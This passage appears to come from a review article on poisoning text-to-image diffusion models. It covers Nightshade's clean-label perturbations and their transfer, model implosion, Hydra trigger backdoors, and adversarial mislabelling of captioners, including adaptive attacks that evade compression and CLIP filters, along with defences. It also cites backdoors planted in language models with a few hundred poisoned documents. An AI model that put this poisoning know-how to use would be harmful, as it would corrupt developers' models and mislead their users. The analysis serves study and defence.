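| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

DiT's denoiser is a transformer, so the type of denoiser doesn't explain the difference. Two stronger attacks also failed on the pixel-space models. Xue and Chen think that training on noisy pictures teaches a denoiser to cope with small changes to its input. White-box access to an entire diffusion model was therefore not enough for these attacks, while Nightshade can succeed with white-box access to one encoder.

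These experiments edited pictures with a finished model and didn't train a model on altered ones, so they don't directly contradict Nightshade's success on DeepFloyd. The training loss, however, gives a reason to expect pixel-space models to resist Nightshade too. At the noisiest steps, a latent model's best guess is close to an average of latents, which the attacker may have moved a long way. In a pixel-space model, the corresponding average is

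$$\bar x_{\text{dog}} + \bar\delta ,$$

the average dog photo plus the average perturbation. If no perturbation changes a pixel value by more than 8 out of 255, this average can't change by more than that either. A model that learned perfectly from such data would draw dogs with a faint pattern over them.

DeepFloyd's design should make the attack even harder. Its first stage generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, which later stages enlarge. Shrinking a 512-pixel training photo to this size averages each eight-by-eight block of pixels into one, so most of the fine detail in a perturbation would disappear.

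Yet Shan and colleagues report success rates of 79–90% against DeepFloyd, nearly the same as against latent models. They don't say which network supplied the image features when they made poison with DeepFloyd, or explain how the poison acts on a model without a VAE. LPIPS doesn't cap the change to individual pixels, so some perturbations may have been coarse enough to survive shrinking, but the shrunken picture would still look like a dog. Their measure also counts as a success any generated picture that CLIP fails to recognise as a dog, which might include badly drawn dogs, but the 200 altered photos should have little effect on how well the model draws dogs either.

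Until someone repeats the experiment and publishes the details, the DeepFloyd figures are weak evidence that clean-label poison works on pixel-space models in general. The evidence for transfer doesn't depend on them, since the average in Shan and colleagues' table without DeepFloyd is 91% for the same model and 81% for different ones. Pixel-space models may also be exposed if part of their training uses latents, as with the large model Jiang and colleagues built.

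### Newer encoders

Many tests that researchers describe as transfer don't change the encoder. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) made perturbations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, tested each against all three, and found very little loss of effectiveness. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes a test from version 1.4 to version 2.1 as black-box transfer. According to Ding and colleagues, all of these versions have the same encoder. The tests support the view that the denoiser and decoder matter less, since changing them doesn't stop the perturbations, but they don't measure the effect of changing the encoder.

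Xue and Chen's work on cleaning altered pictures has a similar ambiguity. They tried to remove the perturbations by passing pictures through a latent diffusion model, which added a little noise and then removed it. For one protection tool, the FID was 297 before cleaning and 300 afterwards, compared with 166 for unaltered pictures. Xue and Chen conclude that perturbations transfer well between latent models. But if the cleaning model belonged to the Stable Diffusion 1 family, its encoder may have been the one the attacker used.

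Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models are a harder test because they have new encoders. FLUX.2-klein's latents are a different size from Stable Diffusion 1.5's, so their values don't correspond directly. Any transfer has to come from both encoders responding to the same visual details.

A few studies of picture protection have tested perturbations made with an older model on newer ones. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* applied perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3. Faces and artworks came out visibly damaged, but the paper calls these results "not yet conclusive". *VOID* tested perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. The pictures came out distorted, with shifted colours, whereas on older models they were reduced to something like random noise. Perturbations thus seem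 to affect newer encoders, but more weakly.

Even this may overstate how well Nightshade transfers. A protection tool succeeds if the output is bad in any way, so almost any large change to the latent can help it, but Nightshade has to move the latents of many dog photos towards the same target. If a new encoder turned each perturbation into a different error, the errors would partly cancel during training, and the model might still draw dogs. No published study seems to have trained a model with one of these newer encoders on Nightshade samples made with an older one, so Wu and colleagues' prediction of low impact could still be correct in that case.

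An attacker doesn't always have to depend on this kind of transfer. Anyone can download FLUX.2-klein, including its encoder, and compute perturbations for it directly. Old poison is less reliable against a new encoder, but if that encoder is public, an attacker can use it to make new poison. The attack may not work as well as it did on Stable Diffusion, though, since a new encoder could also be harder to fool.

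Developers could aim for such resistance deliberately. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents a VAE designed to produce similar latents for similar pictures, and reports that it resists perturbations made by Mist and Glaze. Glaze's developers haven't released its code, so its perturbations were presumably made for some other encoder, and part of the resistance to Glaze may be a failure of transfer. A stricter test would give the attacker the hardened encoder's weights and then train a generator on the resulting poison. If the generator still produced dogs when prompted for dogs, developers would have little reason to keep the encoder secret.

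## 2024: many poisoned concepts at once

Poisoning one concept with Nightshade barely changes what a model draws for unrelated prompts, and two attacks can work on the same model without interfering with each other. Shan and colleagues used 100 samples per concept to make one model draw cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art". A prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. After hundreds of attacks at once, however, the model could no longer draw even unpoisoned concepts, such as "a person" or "a seashell".

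They measured the damage to SDXL with 20,000 prompts from a public set of captioned photos. The alignment score is the average CLIP similarity between each generated picture and its prompt, so it falls when the pictures stop showing what the prompts describe. FID ignores the prompts. It compares the features that a trained network computes for the generated pictures ($g$) and for real photos ($r$), using the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

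$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

A higher FID is worse. Each poisoned concept had 100 samples.

| Model | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise instead of pictures | 0.20 | 49.4 |

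With 250 poisoned concepts, both scores had moved about 70% of the way from clean SDXL's values to those of random noise. The model trained from scratch on a million pictures was more resistant, and its alignment score fell to 0.24 only with 500 poisoned concepts.

Ding and colleagues call this general breakdown model implosion. Bleed-through might be enough to explain it. In the single-concept tests, 100 samples seriously damaged about 18 neighbours out of 2,000 concepts. If 250 randomly chosen concepts each did the same, about nine-tenths of the vocabulary would be a close neighbour of at least one of them. Ding and colleagues point out that implosion also ruins "seashell" and "balloon", which they count as unrelated to every poisoned concept because both lie more than 4.8 away in the text encoder's feature space. But the earlier tests found some bleed-through at distances of up to 9, so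 this cut-off doesn't rule out bleed-through as the cause.

### Matching two graphs

Ding and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat the training of cross-attention as matching two graphs. In one graph, each node is a text and the edges record how similar the texts are. The other graph does the same for images. The training pairs match some texts to images, and the model has to infer the rest of the mapping from these examples.

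They then define a number, Alignment Difficulty, for how hard a set $T$ of $N$ training pairs makes this task:

$$\mathrm{AD}(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big| .$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its caption, and each $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The left-hand sum, the feature term, measures how badly images fit their own captions. A photo of a cat captioned "dog" adds more to it than a photo of a dog with the same caption. The right-hand sum, the structure term, compares image-caption pairs with each other. If one pair has a dog photo, another has a cat photo and both captions say "dog", the captions are close together while the images are far apart, and this mismatch adds to the difficulty. Ding and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which gives the feature term most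 of the weight, and compute all the distances with CLIP, so the result depends on the dataset and not on the generator.

They prove that poisoning more concepts raises the difficulty, under simplified conditions. Their proof makes every distance either 0 or 1 and gives each concept $n$ pairs. The attacker replaces $m$ of these pairs with mislabelled ones in each of $C_P$ concepts. The clean dataset has a difficulty of zero, and the poisoned one has a difficulty of at least

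$$\frac{\alpha\, m\, C_P}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\, m\,(n-m)\, C_P}{N^2}.$$

Each poison sample adds 1 to the sum in the feature term. In the structure term, the sample conflicts with clean images of its own concept, which have similar captions but look different. It also conflicts with clean images of the destination concept, which look similar but have different captions. Both terms of the bound grow with $C_P$.

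However, the proof keeps $m$ fixed, so every extra concept also adds more poisoned samples. The fraction $mC_P/N$ is the poisoned share of the data. If an attacker had a fixed number of poisoned samples, the feature part would be the same whether they covered ten concepts or a thousand, and the structure part would be tiny in a dataset with many concepts. The theorem therefore gives almost no reason to think that spreading poison over more words does more harm than concentrating it.

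Ding and colleagues conjecture that a model implodes when the difficulty passes some level because it can no longer learn all the conflicting associations. Instead, it maps each text to a weighted average of the images linked to it, which may not resemble any recognizable object. This is plausible, since a denoiser trained on squared error tends towards averages when it can't tell the possibilities apart. The attention maps of imploded models also fit the conjecture, as they turn into scattered noise, and in a prompt such as "a photo of dog wearing hat" the maps for the two objects become nearly identical. But the theory can't predict the level of difficulty at which a model will implode, and its difficulty values aren't comparable between datasets.

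### Forty samples per concept

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-caption pairs. They chose the poisoned concepts from 500 common nouns and gave each a random destination concept and 40 poison samples. For the dirty-label samples, they paired generated images of the destination concept with real captions for the poisoned concept. For the clean-label samples, they used Nightshade's published code to perturb images of the poisoned concept.

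They then prompted each model for 1,000 concepts, half of them never poisoned, and generated five pictures of each. A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.236, which 90% of the original model's pictures exceed. It counted as usable if it also passed a threshold on an automatic score for visual appeal. This check catches some meaningless pictures that pass the CLIP threshold.

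| Poisoned concepts | Share of data poisoned | Difficulty, dirty-label | Difficulty, clean-label | Accurate, dirty-label | Accurate, clean-label | Usable, dirty-label | Usable, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 0.441 | 90% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 0.446 | 65% | 73% | 58% | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 0.453 | 43% | 62% | 42% | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 0.465 | 36% | 57% | 36% | 47% |

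Clean-label poison did less damage at every level. Poisoning 250 concepts with clean labels left 55% of pictures usable, about the same as poisoning 100 with dirty labels. Even poisoning 500 concepts with clean labels left more pictures accurate and usable than poisoning 250 with dirty labels. An attacker who uses accurate captions thus needs to poison at least twice as many concepts for the same effect.

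This comparison is fairer than the Nightshade paper's, where the clean-label attack also had better captions and more uniform destination images. It supports the expectation that mislabelled samples are stronger when everything else is similar. However, it measures general damage, and the ratio could differ for an attack on a single word.

In both cases, the damage extended to unpoisoned concepts. With 500 concepts poisoned by clean-label samples, 58% of pictures were accurate for poisoned concepts and 55% for unpoisoned ones. With 100 concepts poisoned, accuracy was higher for poisoned concepts (81%) than for unpoisoned ones (72%). Forty samples per concept were evidently too few to replace a concept reliably, but 4,000 samples across 100 concepts were enough to harm the whole model. When Ding and colleagues instead used 1% of the data to poison one concept, accuracy fell to 12% for that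 concept and stayed at 83% for unpoisoned ones.

### Why clean-label poison acts more slowly

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between image and caption. CLIP still recognizes a slightly altered photo of a bird as a bird, so pairing it with the word "bird" adds little difficulty. With 500 poisoned concepts, the feature term rose from 0.514 to 0.547 for clean-label poison and to 0.703 for dirty-label poison. The close match between image and caption weakens clean-label poison but also hides it from an alignment filter.

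The figures only partly support this explanation. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for dirty-label poison in 100 concepts. If difficulty determined the damage, the clean-label model should have done slightly better, but it did clearly worse, with 47% of pictures usable compared with 58% for the dirty-label model.

Using CLIP to measure distances probably explains this. CLIP's features miss much of the change Nightshade makes to a latent, but the denoiser still trains on the altered latents. Alignment Difficulty therefore tracks the damage within each kind of attack but underestimates clean-label poison relative to dirty-label poison. A simpler reason for the slower effect is that each perturbation moves a latent only part of the way toward the target concept, so each sample changes the model less.

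Clean-label poison reduced the visual appeal of the model's pictures more than dirty-label poison did. With 500 concepts poisoned, 72% of pictures passed the test of visual appeal under clean-label poison, compared with 77% under dirty-label poison. The model may have learned some of the distortion in the altered latents, which is absent from real images of a destination concept.

Ding and colleagues tested other models only with mislabelled (dirty-label) samples. After 100 concepts were poisoned, 50% of SDXL's pictures were usable, compared with only 18% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's. Many of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were a single block of colour. It has the same image encoder as version 1.5, and Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder handles unusual latents poorly. This is a guess, because the two versions also have different denoisers.

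### The number of concepts or the amount of poison

The main experiment increased the number of concepts and the amount of poison together, so it can't show which causes implosion. Some evidence suggests that more poison alone isn't enough.

In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models from scratch after swapping captions between randomly chosen images. Models trained with up to 7.5% of captions wrong produced better and more varied images than models trained on clean data. The researchers tested shares up to 20%, and quality began to fall above 7.5%, though on some measures these models still beat the clean one. By contrast, when Ding and colleagues trained a model from scratch with 100 concepts poisoned, its share of usable images fell from 73% to 52%.

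The two studies used different datasets and measures, but their results differ greatly for similar amounts of mismatch. Random swaps pair the word "dog" with thousands of different things, whose effects mostly cancel, while poison always pairs it with cats. The feature term of Alignment Difficulty adds up mismatches regardless of their direction, so it would give the two datasets about the same difficulty.

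A very small vocabulary also seems to protect a model. Ding and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and poisoned up to all ten. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of the data was poison, yet the model drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time, compared with 96% for a clean model. The results were erratic (62% with only two classes poisoned), but they didn't get worse as the poison increased. Ding and colleagues conclude that these models didn't implode, probably because ten associations are easy to learn even when most are partly wrong.

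Keeping the poisoned share at 8%, say, and spreading it over one, ten, 100 and 500 concepts would be a more direct test.

### Forty per cent of the data

Poisoning 500 concepts with 40 samples each takes 20,000 samples, which make up 40% of the data used to update the model. Ding and colleagues describe 40 samples per concept as a very weak attack, which is true of each concept alone, at only 0.08% of the data. The proportion of poison was also high in Nightshade's SDXL test, which used 25,000 samples to poison 250 concepts. These were added to 100,000 clean pictures according to the main text, or 50,000 according to the appendix, so poison made up 20% or 33% of the total.

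An outsider can't choose which pictures go into an update. If a developer draws 50,000 pictures at random from a web-scale collection, 40% of the update will be poison only if about 40% of the collection is. In LAION-400M, that would be 160 million pictures, 4,000 times the 40,000 that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could control. Poisoning 100 concepts needs only 8%, but that would still be 32 million pictures.

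An attacker would have much better prospects if only the number of poison samples mattered, since 20,000 is less than 40,000. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, says that only the number matters in poisoning generally. Its evidence comes from language models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 poison samples gave a success rate above 80% with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

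This probably doesn't apply to implosion. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding clean text does little to counteract it. Clean pictures of dogs, however, do counteract poison aimed at the word "dog", and in Nightshade's single-concept tests the amount of poison needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept. Training settings may also matter. In the language-model experiments, lowering the learning rate 16-fold raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. Ding and colleagues used only one learning rate for their poisoned LAION models, so a developer who uses a lower one might see less damage.

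The best available guide to training from scratch is Nightshade's test on a million clean pictures, where poisoning 500 concepts took 50,000 samples, or about 5% of the total. The same share of 600 million pictures would be 30 million. No single attacker could plausibly place that many, but Nightshade's users together might come closer. Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of the program in its first five days. If every download led to 100 altered pictures online, there would be 25 million. That assumption is generous, because many people who download a program hardly use it. A developer would also have to collect nearly all of the pictures. Implosion is more plausible in a small update that draws heavily on a few sources, such as art websites where many members alter their work.

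### Repairing an imploded model

Ding and colleagues examined three defences against clean-label poison. An alignment filter strict enough to remove half the poison would also remove 21% of the clean pairs. In the 500-concept experiment, this would leave 10,000 poison samples among about 33,700 pairs, so the poisoned share would fall only from 40% to 30%.

To assess a filter based on training loss, the researchers estimated the loss from how much each sample adds to the Alignment Difficulty, rather than measuring it directly. The structure part of this estimate was nearly the same for clean and poisoned samples. Because the measure doesn't capture clean-label poison well, the result is weak evidence about real loss filters, although it agrees with the earlier tests on Nightshade.

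They also tried to repair the 500-concept clean-label model by training it on clean data only. Accuracy rose from 57% to 70% after 10,000 pictures, but only to 73% after 30,000, the number of clean pictures in the poisoned update. This recovered half of the lost accuracy. They advise developers to go back to the last version saved before the attack, which probably takes less compute.

This advice works well for an update, because an imploded model is hard to overlook and the previous version is usually still available. It doesn't help a developer whose model was poisoned from the start of its training, because every saved version was trained on the same data. It also doesn't remove the poison from the dataset, so the next update could fail the same way.

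### Five hundred backdoors in one model

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put hundreds of false associations into a model without making it implode. Each association is a backdoor that needs a rare trigger word. For example, the model draws a sandwich when the trigger comes before "sunglass" in the prompt, but otherwise draws sunglasses as usual.

The Hydra method searches for trigger words that move the prompt towards the destination concept in the text encoder's feature space but disturb other prompts as little as possible. It then trains the text encoder and the denoiser on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs. Some of the clean pairs also contain trigger words, which teaches the model to ignore a trigger that appears with the wrong concept.

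In the main test, eight attackers took turns modifying Stable Diffusion 1.5, planting 500 backdoors in total. According to human judges, prompts with triggers produced the destination concept 97.5% of the time, and ordinary prompts produced correct pictures 96.6% of the time. FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. The human figures are based on 100 pictures per model, each judged by one person, but the automatic scores are similar.

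These results support the idea that conflict between associations, and not just the number of false ones, causes implosion. A trigger gives the false association its own text, so the model doesn't have to link the same words to both sunglasses and sandwiches. In a smaller test with 50 backdoors, replacing the selected triggers with random rare words cut accuracy on ordinary prompts from 98% to 45%.

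Wang and colleagues also ran Nightshade in this setting. The accuracy of ordinary prompts fell from 83% with 50 poisoned concepts to 59% with 500, but FID stayed between 20 and 22, well below the 39.6 that Shan and colleagues measured in SDXL. Apparently, the pictures were often wrong but had not turned into noise. Nightshade has no trigger, so a prompt for a poisoned concept is supposed to produce the wrong picture. If the ordinary prompts included such concepts, part of the fall in accuracy is the attack's intended effect rather than a general collapse.

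Hydra's attackers need far more access than Nightshade's. They need the whole model's weights, train it themselves on mislabelled poisoned pairs, and then distribute the altered model. This threatens people who download models modified by strangers. Hydra's backdoors still worked 89% of the time after five other attacks on the same model, and further fine-tuning weakened them only gradually. Existing detectors found few of the triggered prompts on two of the three datasets. Users also see no collapse in the model that would prompt them to return to an earlier version.

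## 2025: poisoning through the machine that writes the captions

When researchers designed Nightshade, many developers still trained on the captions that websites attach to pictures. Developers have since largely switched to machine-written captions. This corrects mislabelled pictures, but it also lets an attacker create false captions by altering the pictures, which Wu and colleagues call adversarial mislabelling. For example, an attacker slightly alters a photo of a statue so that the developer's captioner describes it as a cat. A generator trained on many such pairs then draws statues when users ask for cats.

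### Who writes the captions now

Wu and colleagues read the documentation of 13 image generators released from 2022 to 2024. For SDXL, FLUX and Lumina-T2X, they found nothing concrete about the training data or the captions. For nine of the other ten, the documentation mentions pictures from the internet. Of those ten, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 trained on web captions, and the other eight used captioners. OpenAI was the first to report, for DALL-E 3 in 2023, that machine-written captions made a model significantly better. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the developers of the other six models used public ones, whose weights anyone can download.

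Captioning by vision-language models has since become standard in the industry, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation. Several projects use Qwen3-VL, a family of public models from Alibaba. A small version captioned the 100 million pictures in *GPIC* (2026), an open dataset, and a larger one wrote the captions for *i1* (2026), an open generator. JoyAI-Image, a generator from the Chinese retailer JD, uses a medium-sized version.

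GPIC's developers rejected commercial captioners as too expensive. At the prices Wu and colleagues quote, captioning 100 million pictures once would cost $60,000 with Microsoft's service or $150,000 with Google's. The developers of *MONET* (2026), another open dataset, did pay for a commercial captioner. They trained a generator on captions half from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and half from the public InternVL3-8B.

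Some developers have their own captioners. *Z-Image* (2025) describes one trained partly on captions that human experts had corrected, and ByteDance refined its own for *Seedream 4.0* (2025), a commercial model. OpenAI and Google now disclose little about captioning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sources of the training data but not the captions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* refer readers to the cards of the underlying Gemini models for information about training data.

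Developers still train on some web captions. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set with three groups of captions: original web text, captions from a Qwen-VL model, and combinations of the two. The original text often names a plant or a cartoon character that the captioner can't identify. Z-Image's developers also use some original text for this reason, but only with a small probability.

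### What recaptioning does to each kind of poison

Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw statues for the prompt "cat". The poisoned concept is "cat" and the destination concept is "statue". Recaptioning corrects ordinary dirty-label samples because the captioner describes the statues as statues.

The false captions can remain in the training data only where the developer keeps the original text, and even then filters may remove them. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image both check original captions with alignment filters, which catch most ordinary mislabelling.

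Clean-label samples largely keep their effect, as in the earlier test with BLIP, because a new caption doesn't change the latent.

### A statue that the captioner describes as a cat

A captioner has its own image encoder, which turns a picture into features, and a language model that writes a caption based on them. Wu and colleagues start with a photo of a statue and a photo of a cat, and search for the perturbation

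$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x_{\text{statue}}+\delta),\, \phi(x_{\text{cat}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon ,$$

where $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder, $D$ is a distance between features, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Once the statue's features are close to the cat's, the language model tends to write the caption it would have written for the cat photo.

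This formula is almost the same as the one Shan and colleagues use for Nightshade, but it uses a different encoder and swaps the roles of the two pictures. To make the prompt "cat" produce statues, Nightshade would alter the cat photo.

| | Nightshade | Adversarial mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Picture the attacker alters | A cat | A statue |
| Encoder under attack | The generator's | The captioner's |
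| Caption in the training data | About a cat, accurate | About a cat, false |
| Latent in the training data | Part of the way from a cat's to a statue's | Close to a statue's |
| Where the false association arises | In the latent | In the caption |

The attacker doesn't write the false caption and may even have posted the photo with an accurate one. The training pair is still dirty-label because its final caption is wrong. Wu and colleagues say the attack combines the stealth of clean-label poison with the effect of dirty-label poison. That description fits the picture on its website, but in the training set the statues captioned "cat" are as easy to spot as any other mislabelled pictures.

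In return, the attacker gets a stronger training signal. This attack uses a real photo of the destination concept, while Nightshade's perturbations move a latent only part of the way there. So the attack should also work on models that train directly on pixels, where clean-label perturbations have much less to exploit, but Wu and colleagues tested only latent models.

### How often captioners got it wrong

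The researchers tested the attack on three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, using each captioner's own image encoder. The pictures came from LAION-Aesthetic and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many high-resolution photographs. From the 100 most common concepts in each, they drew 25 pairs, such as cat and statue. For that pair, an attack succeeded only if the caption mentioned the cat, did not mention the statue, and matched the cat photo better than the statue photo according to CLIP. The table gives the share of altered pictures that met all three conditions.

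| Captioner | LAION-Aesthetic | Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

Wu and colleagues think the attack did worse on LAION-Aesthetic because many of its pictures show one object on a plain background, which leaves less detail to hide a perturbation in. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit commonly used to test attacks on classifiers. They call such changes imperceptible but didn't test this on people.

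The developer's instructions to the captioner made little difference. Wu and colleagues gave CogVLM five instructions, including one for a caption of at most twenty words and one for the most detailed caption possible. With every instruction, the captions of altered pictures matched the cat photo at least 94% as well as the cat photo's own caption did.

This result matters for newer datasets, whose developers often ask for long, careful captions. The captioning instruction in *Lens* (2026) calls for a detailed paragraph of up to 500 words on each of 800 million pictures. The one in *SeFi-Image* (2026) tells the captioner to describe only what is visible and not to guess. But CogVLM was just as wrong when told to describe the image without speculation. The language model depends on the encoder's features, so telling it to be careful doesn't help if those features are wrong.

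Captioners have other weaknesses. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) got captioners to produce the attacker's chosen captions 94–96% of the time by changing 7 of the 577 patches that a captioner divides a picture into. The same changes worked on different pictures, so the attacker didn't have to compute new ones for each.

### From wrong captions to wrong pictures

To see whether the false captions would poison a generator, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on 12,500 image-caption pairs. They poisoned 25 concepts with 125 samples each, for a total of 3,125, or 25% of the data. For comparison, they trained models on the same pictures without perturbations, with the false captions attached by hand. The table shows how often CLIP did not classify a generated picture as the poisoned concept. For a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figure was 9%.

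| Model | Adversarial mislabelling | Ordinary mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. The success rate was 97% with 500 poison samples for each of the 25 concepts, which together made up 2.5% of the data.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their samples are more potent than ordinary mislabelled ones. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they outperformed mislabelled samples by one to ten percentage points with every combination of captioner and dataset. The altered pictures also had a higher training loss, which would make the model change more at each step. But the two kinds of poison were about equally effective on SDXL and FLUX, so the advantage may not extend to larger models.

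The attack seems to have needed few samples partly because the update was small, so the 125 samples for each concept made up 1% of the data. In the Nightshade paper, adding 1,000 mislabelled samples to 100,000 clean pairs, again about 1%, made SDXL fail more than 90% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, as few as 25 samples per concept gave a success rate of 58%, and 50 gave 82%.

Some of these failures may come from general damage to the model, since a quarter of the data was poisoned. Ding and colleagues found that poisoning 8% of an update, spread over 100 concepts, also harmed unpoisoned concepts. Wu and colleagues don't report scores for unpoisoned concepts, and their measure counts an unrecognisable picture as a successful attack. They do say that SDXL's pictures often showed the destination concept, so the attack did more than damage the model.

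The experiments also used only samples that the captioner had already mislabelled. If the captioner mislabels 72% of altered pictures, an attacker who wants 125 such samples must place about 174 pictures in the dataset. The rest become ordinary photos of statues with accurate captions, which take the attacker some effort but don't reveal the attack.

### Access to the captioner instead of the generator

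Wu and colleagues' attack needs no access to the diffusion model, whereas they say that clean-label attacks require white-box access to it. The same poisoned pairs worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, because the captions are false whichever model trains on them. In its basic form, the attack does require white-box access to the captioner, but only to the weights of its image encoder, since the language model doesn't appear in the objective.

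Attackers can often get access to the captioner easily, because so many developers use public ones. A single perturbation can also work against every generator whose developer uses the same captioner. The spread of Qwen3-VL could increase this risk, although an attack on one version will work on another only if their image encoders respond similarly. Wu and colleagues did not test any version of Qwen3-VL.

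The basic attack transfers very poorly. Perturbations made for one captioner caused fewer than 1% of the intended errors in others. Nightshade's poison transferred far better between generators, though success there meant a wrong picture rather than a wrong caption. Wu and colleagues had predicted that clean-label poison would transfer poorly, but the evidence shows poor transfer for their own basic attack instead.

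They then designed a version for attackers who don't have the captioner's weights. It made LLaVA write the wrong caption for 73% of pictures and BLIP-3 for 81%, but CogVLM for only 19%. They suspect CogVLM did better because it has a newer image encoder that was trained differently. Captioners from 2025 and 2026 might resist for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

An attacker also has to guess which captioner a developer will use, perhaps years after the pictures go online. How the developer prepares the pictures may matter too. *i1* crops and shrinks each picture before captioning it, which changes the perturbation, while GPIC's captioner received whole pictures.

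Commercial captioners are a stricter test because outsiders can't see their weights. Microsoft's captioner mislabelled 42% of the altered pictures and Google's 45%. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on mislabelled pictures and their captions, the poisoning succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Their headline figure of "over 73%" therefore measures how often poisoning succeeded with pictures already known to be mislabelled, not the share of altered pictures that the captioners mislabelled.

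These tests used the four pairs of concepts on which the basic attack had worked best, so the average concept might be harder to poison. But an attacker can also select the best pairs, because anyone can pay to have a picture captioned and see the result. Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

### Defences

A developer can compress, blur or add noise to a picture before captioning it, then pair the caption with the unchanged original. This takes little compute and disrupts the fine detail the perturbation depends on. An adaptive attacker can account for this defence when computing the perturbation. Wu and colleagues tested both cases with CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

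| Change before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Wrong captions, adaptive attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression stopped the basic attack completely but did almost nothing against the adaptive one. The adaptive attack was designed to withstand compression, but it also did much better than the basic one against blur and noise. With noise as the defence, a quarter of the captions were still wrong, which was enough to corrupt more than half of the generated pictures, so a defence has to be very thorough.

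Filtering the finished pairs has similar limits. A filter for picture quality removed 6% of the poison and a filter for caption quality removed 1%, while each discarded 5% of the clean data. Neither did much better than deleting pairs at random, but an alignment filter removed all of the poison. The basic perturbation works on one encoder and hardly transfers to others, so the filter's CLIP model still represents the picture as a statue and gives the caption about a cat a low score.

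An attacker who also optimises against CLIP can remove this protection. The adaptive attack raised the score of the false pairs until the filter caught only 6% of them. This test assumed that the attacker knew exactly which filter the developer used. The version for unknown captioners wasn't designed to evade filters, but the alignment filter still caught only 13% of its samples. Perturbations that work on many image encoders probably work on the filter's encoder too.

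Some developers may not be running this filter after captioning, when it would help. Z-Image's pipeline checks how well each picture matches its web caption before the captioner writes a new one. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes alignment filters only for the original captions. A photo of a statue with the web caption "statue" would pass such a check and could then receive a false caption that nobody compares with the picture. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists a CLIP filter for image-text pairs without limiting it to original captions. Running the filter again after captioning would take little compute and should stop the basic attack.

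A more thorough defence is to clean each picture with a diffusion model, which adds noise to it and then removes the noise along with the perturbation. Wu and colleagues found that this cut wrong captions under the adaptive attack to 1.7%, but it also damaged the clean pictures, so their captions became less accurate. The average CLIP similarity between clean pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and over a quarter of the training set fell below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding pairs. A generator trained on captions of cleaned pictures drew no birds when prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea.

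Cleaning is also slow, taking more than 26 days for 50,000 pictures on one graphics card. At that speed, the same card would need over 140 years to clean GPIC's 100 million pictures. Wu and colleagues used a published cleaning model with its default settings, and a newer model might be faster and do less damage.

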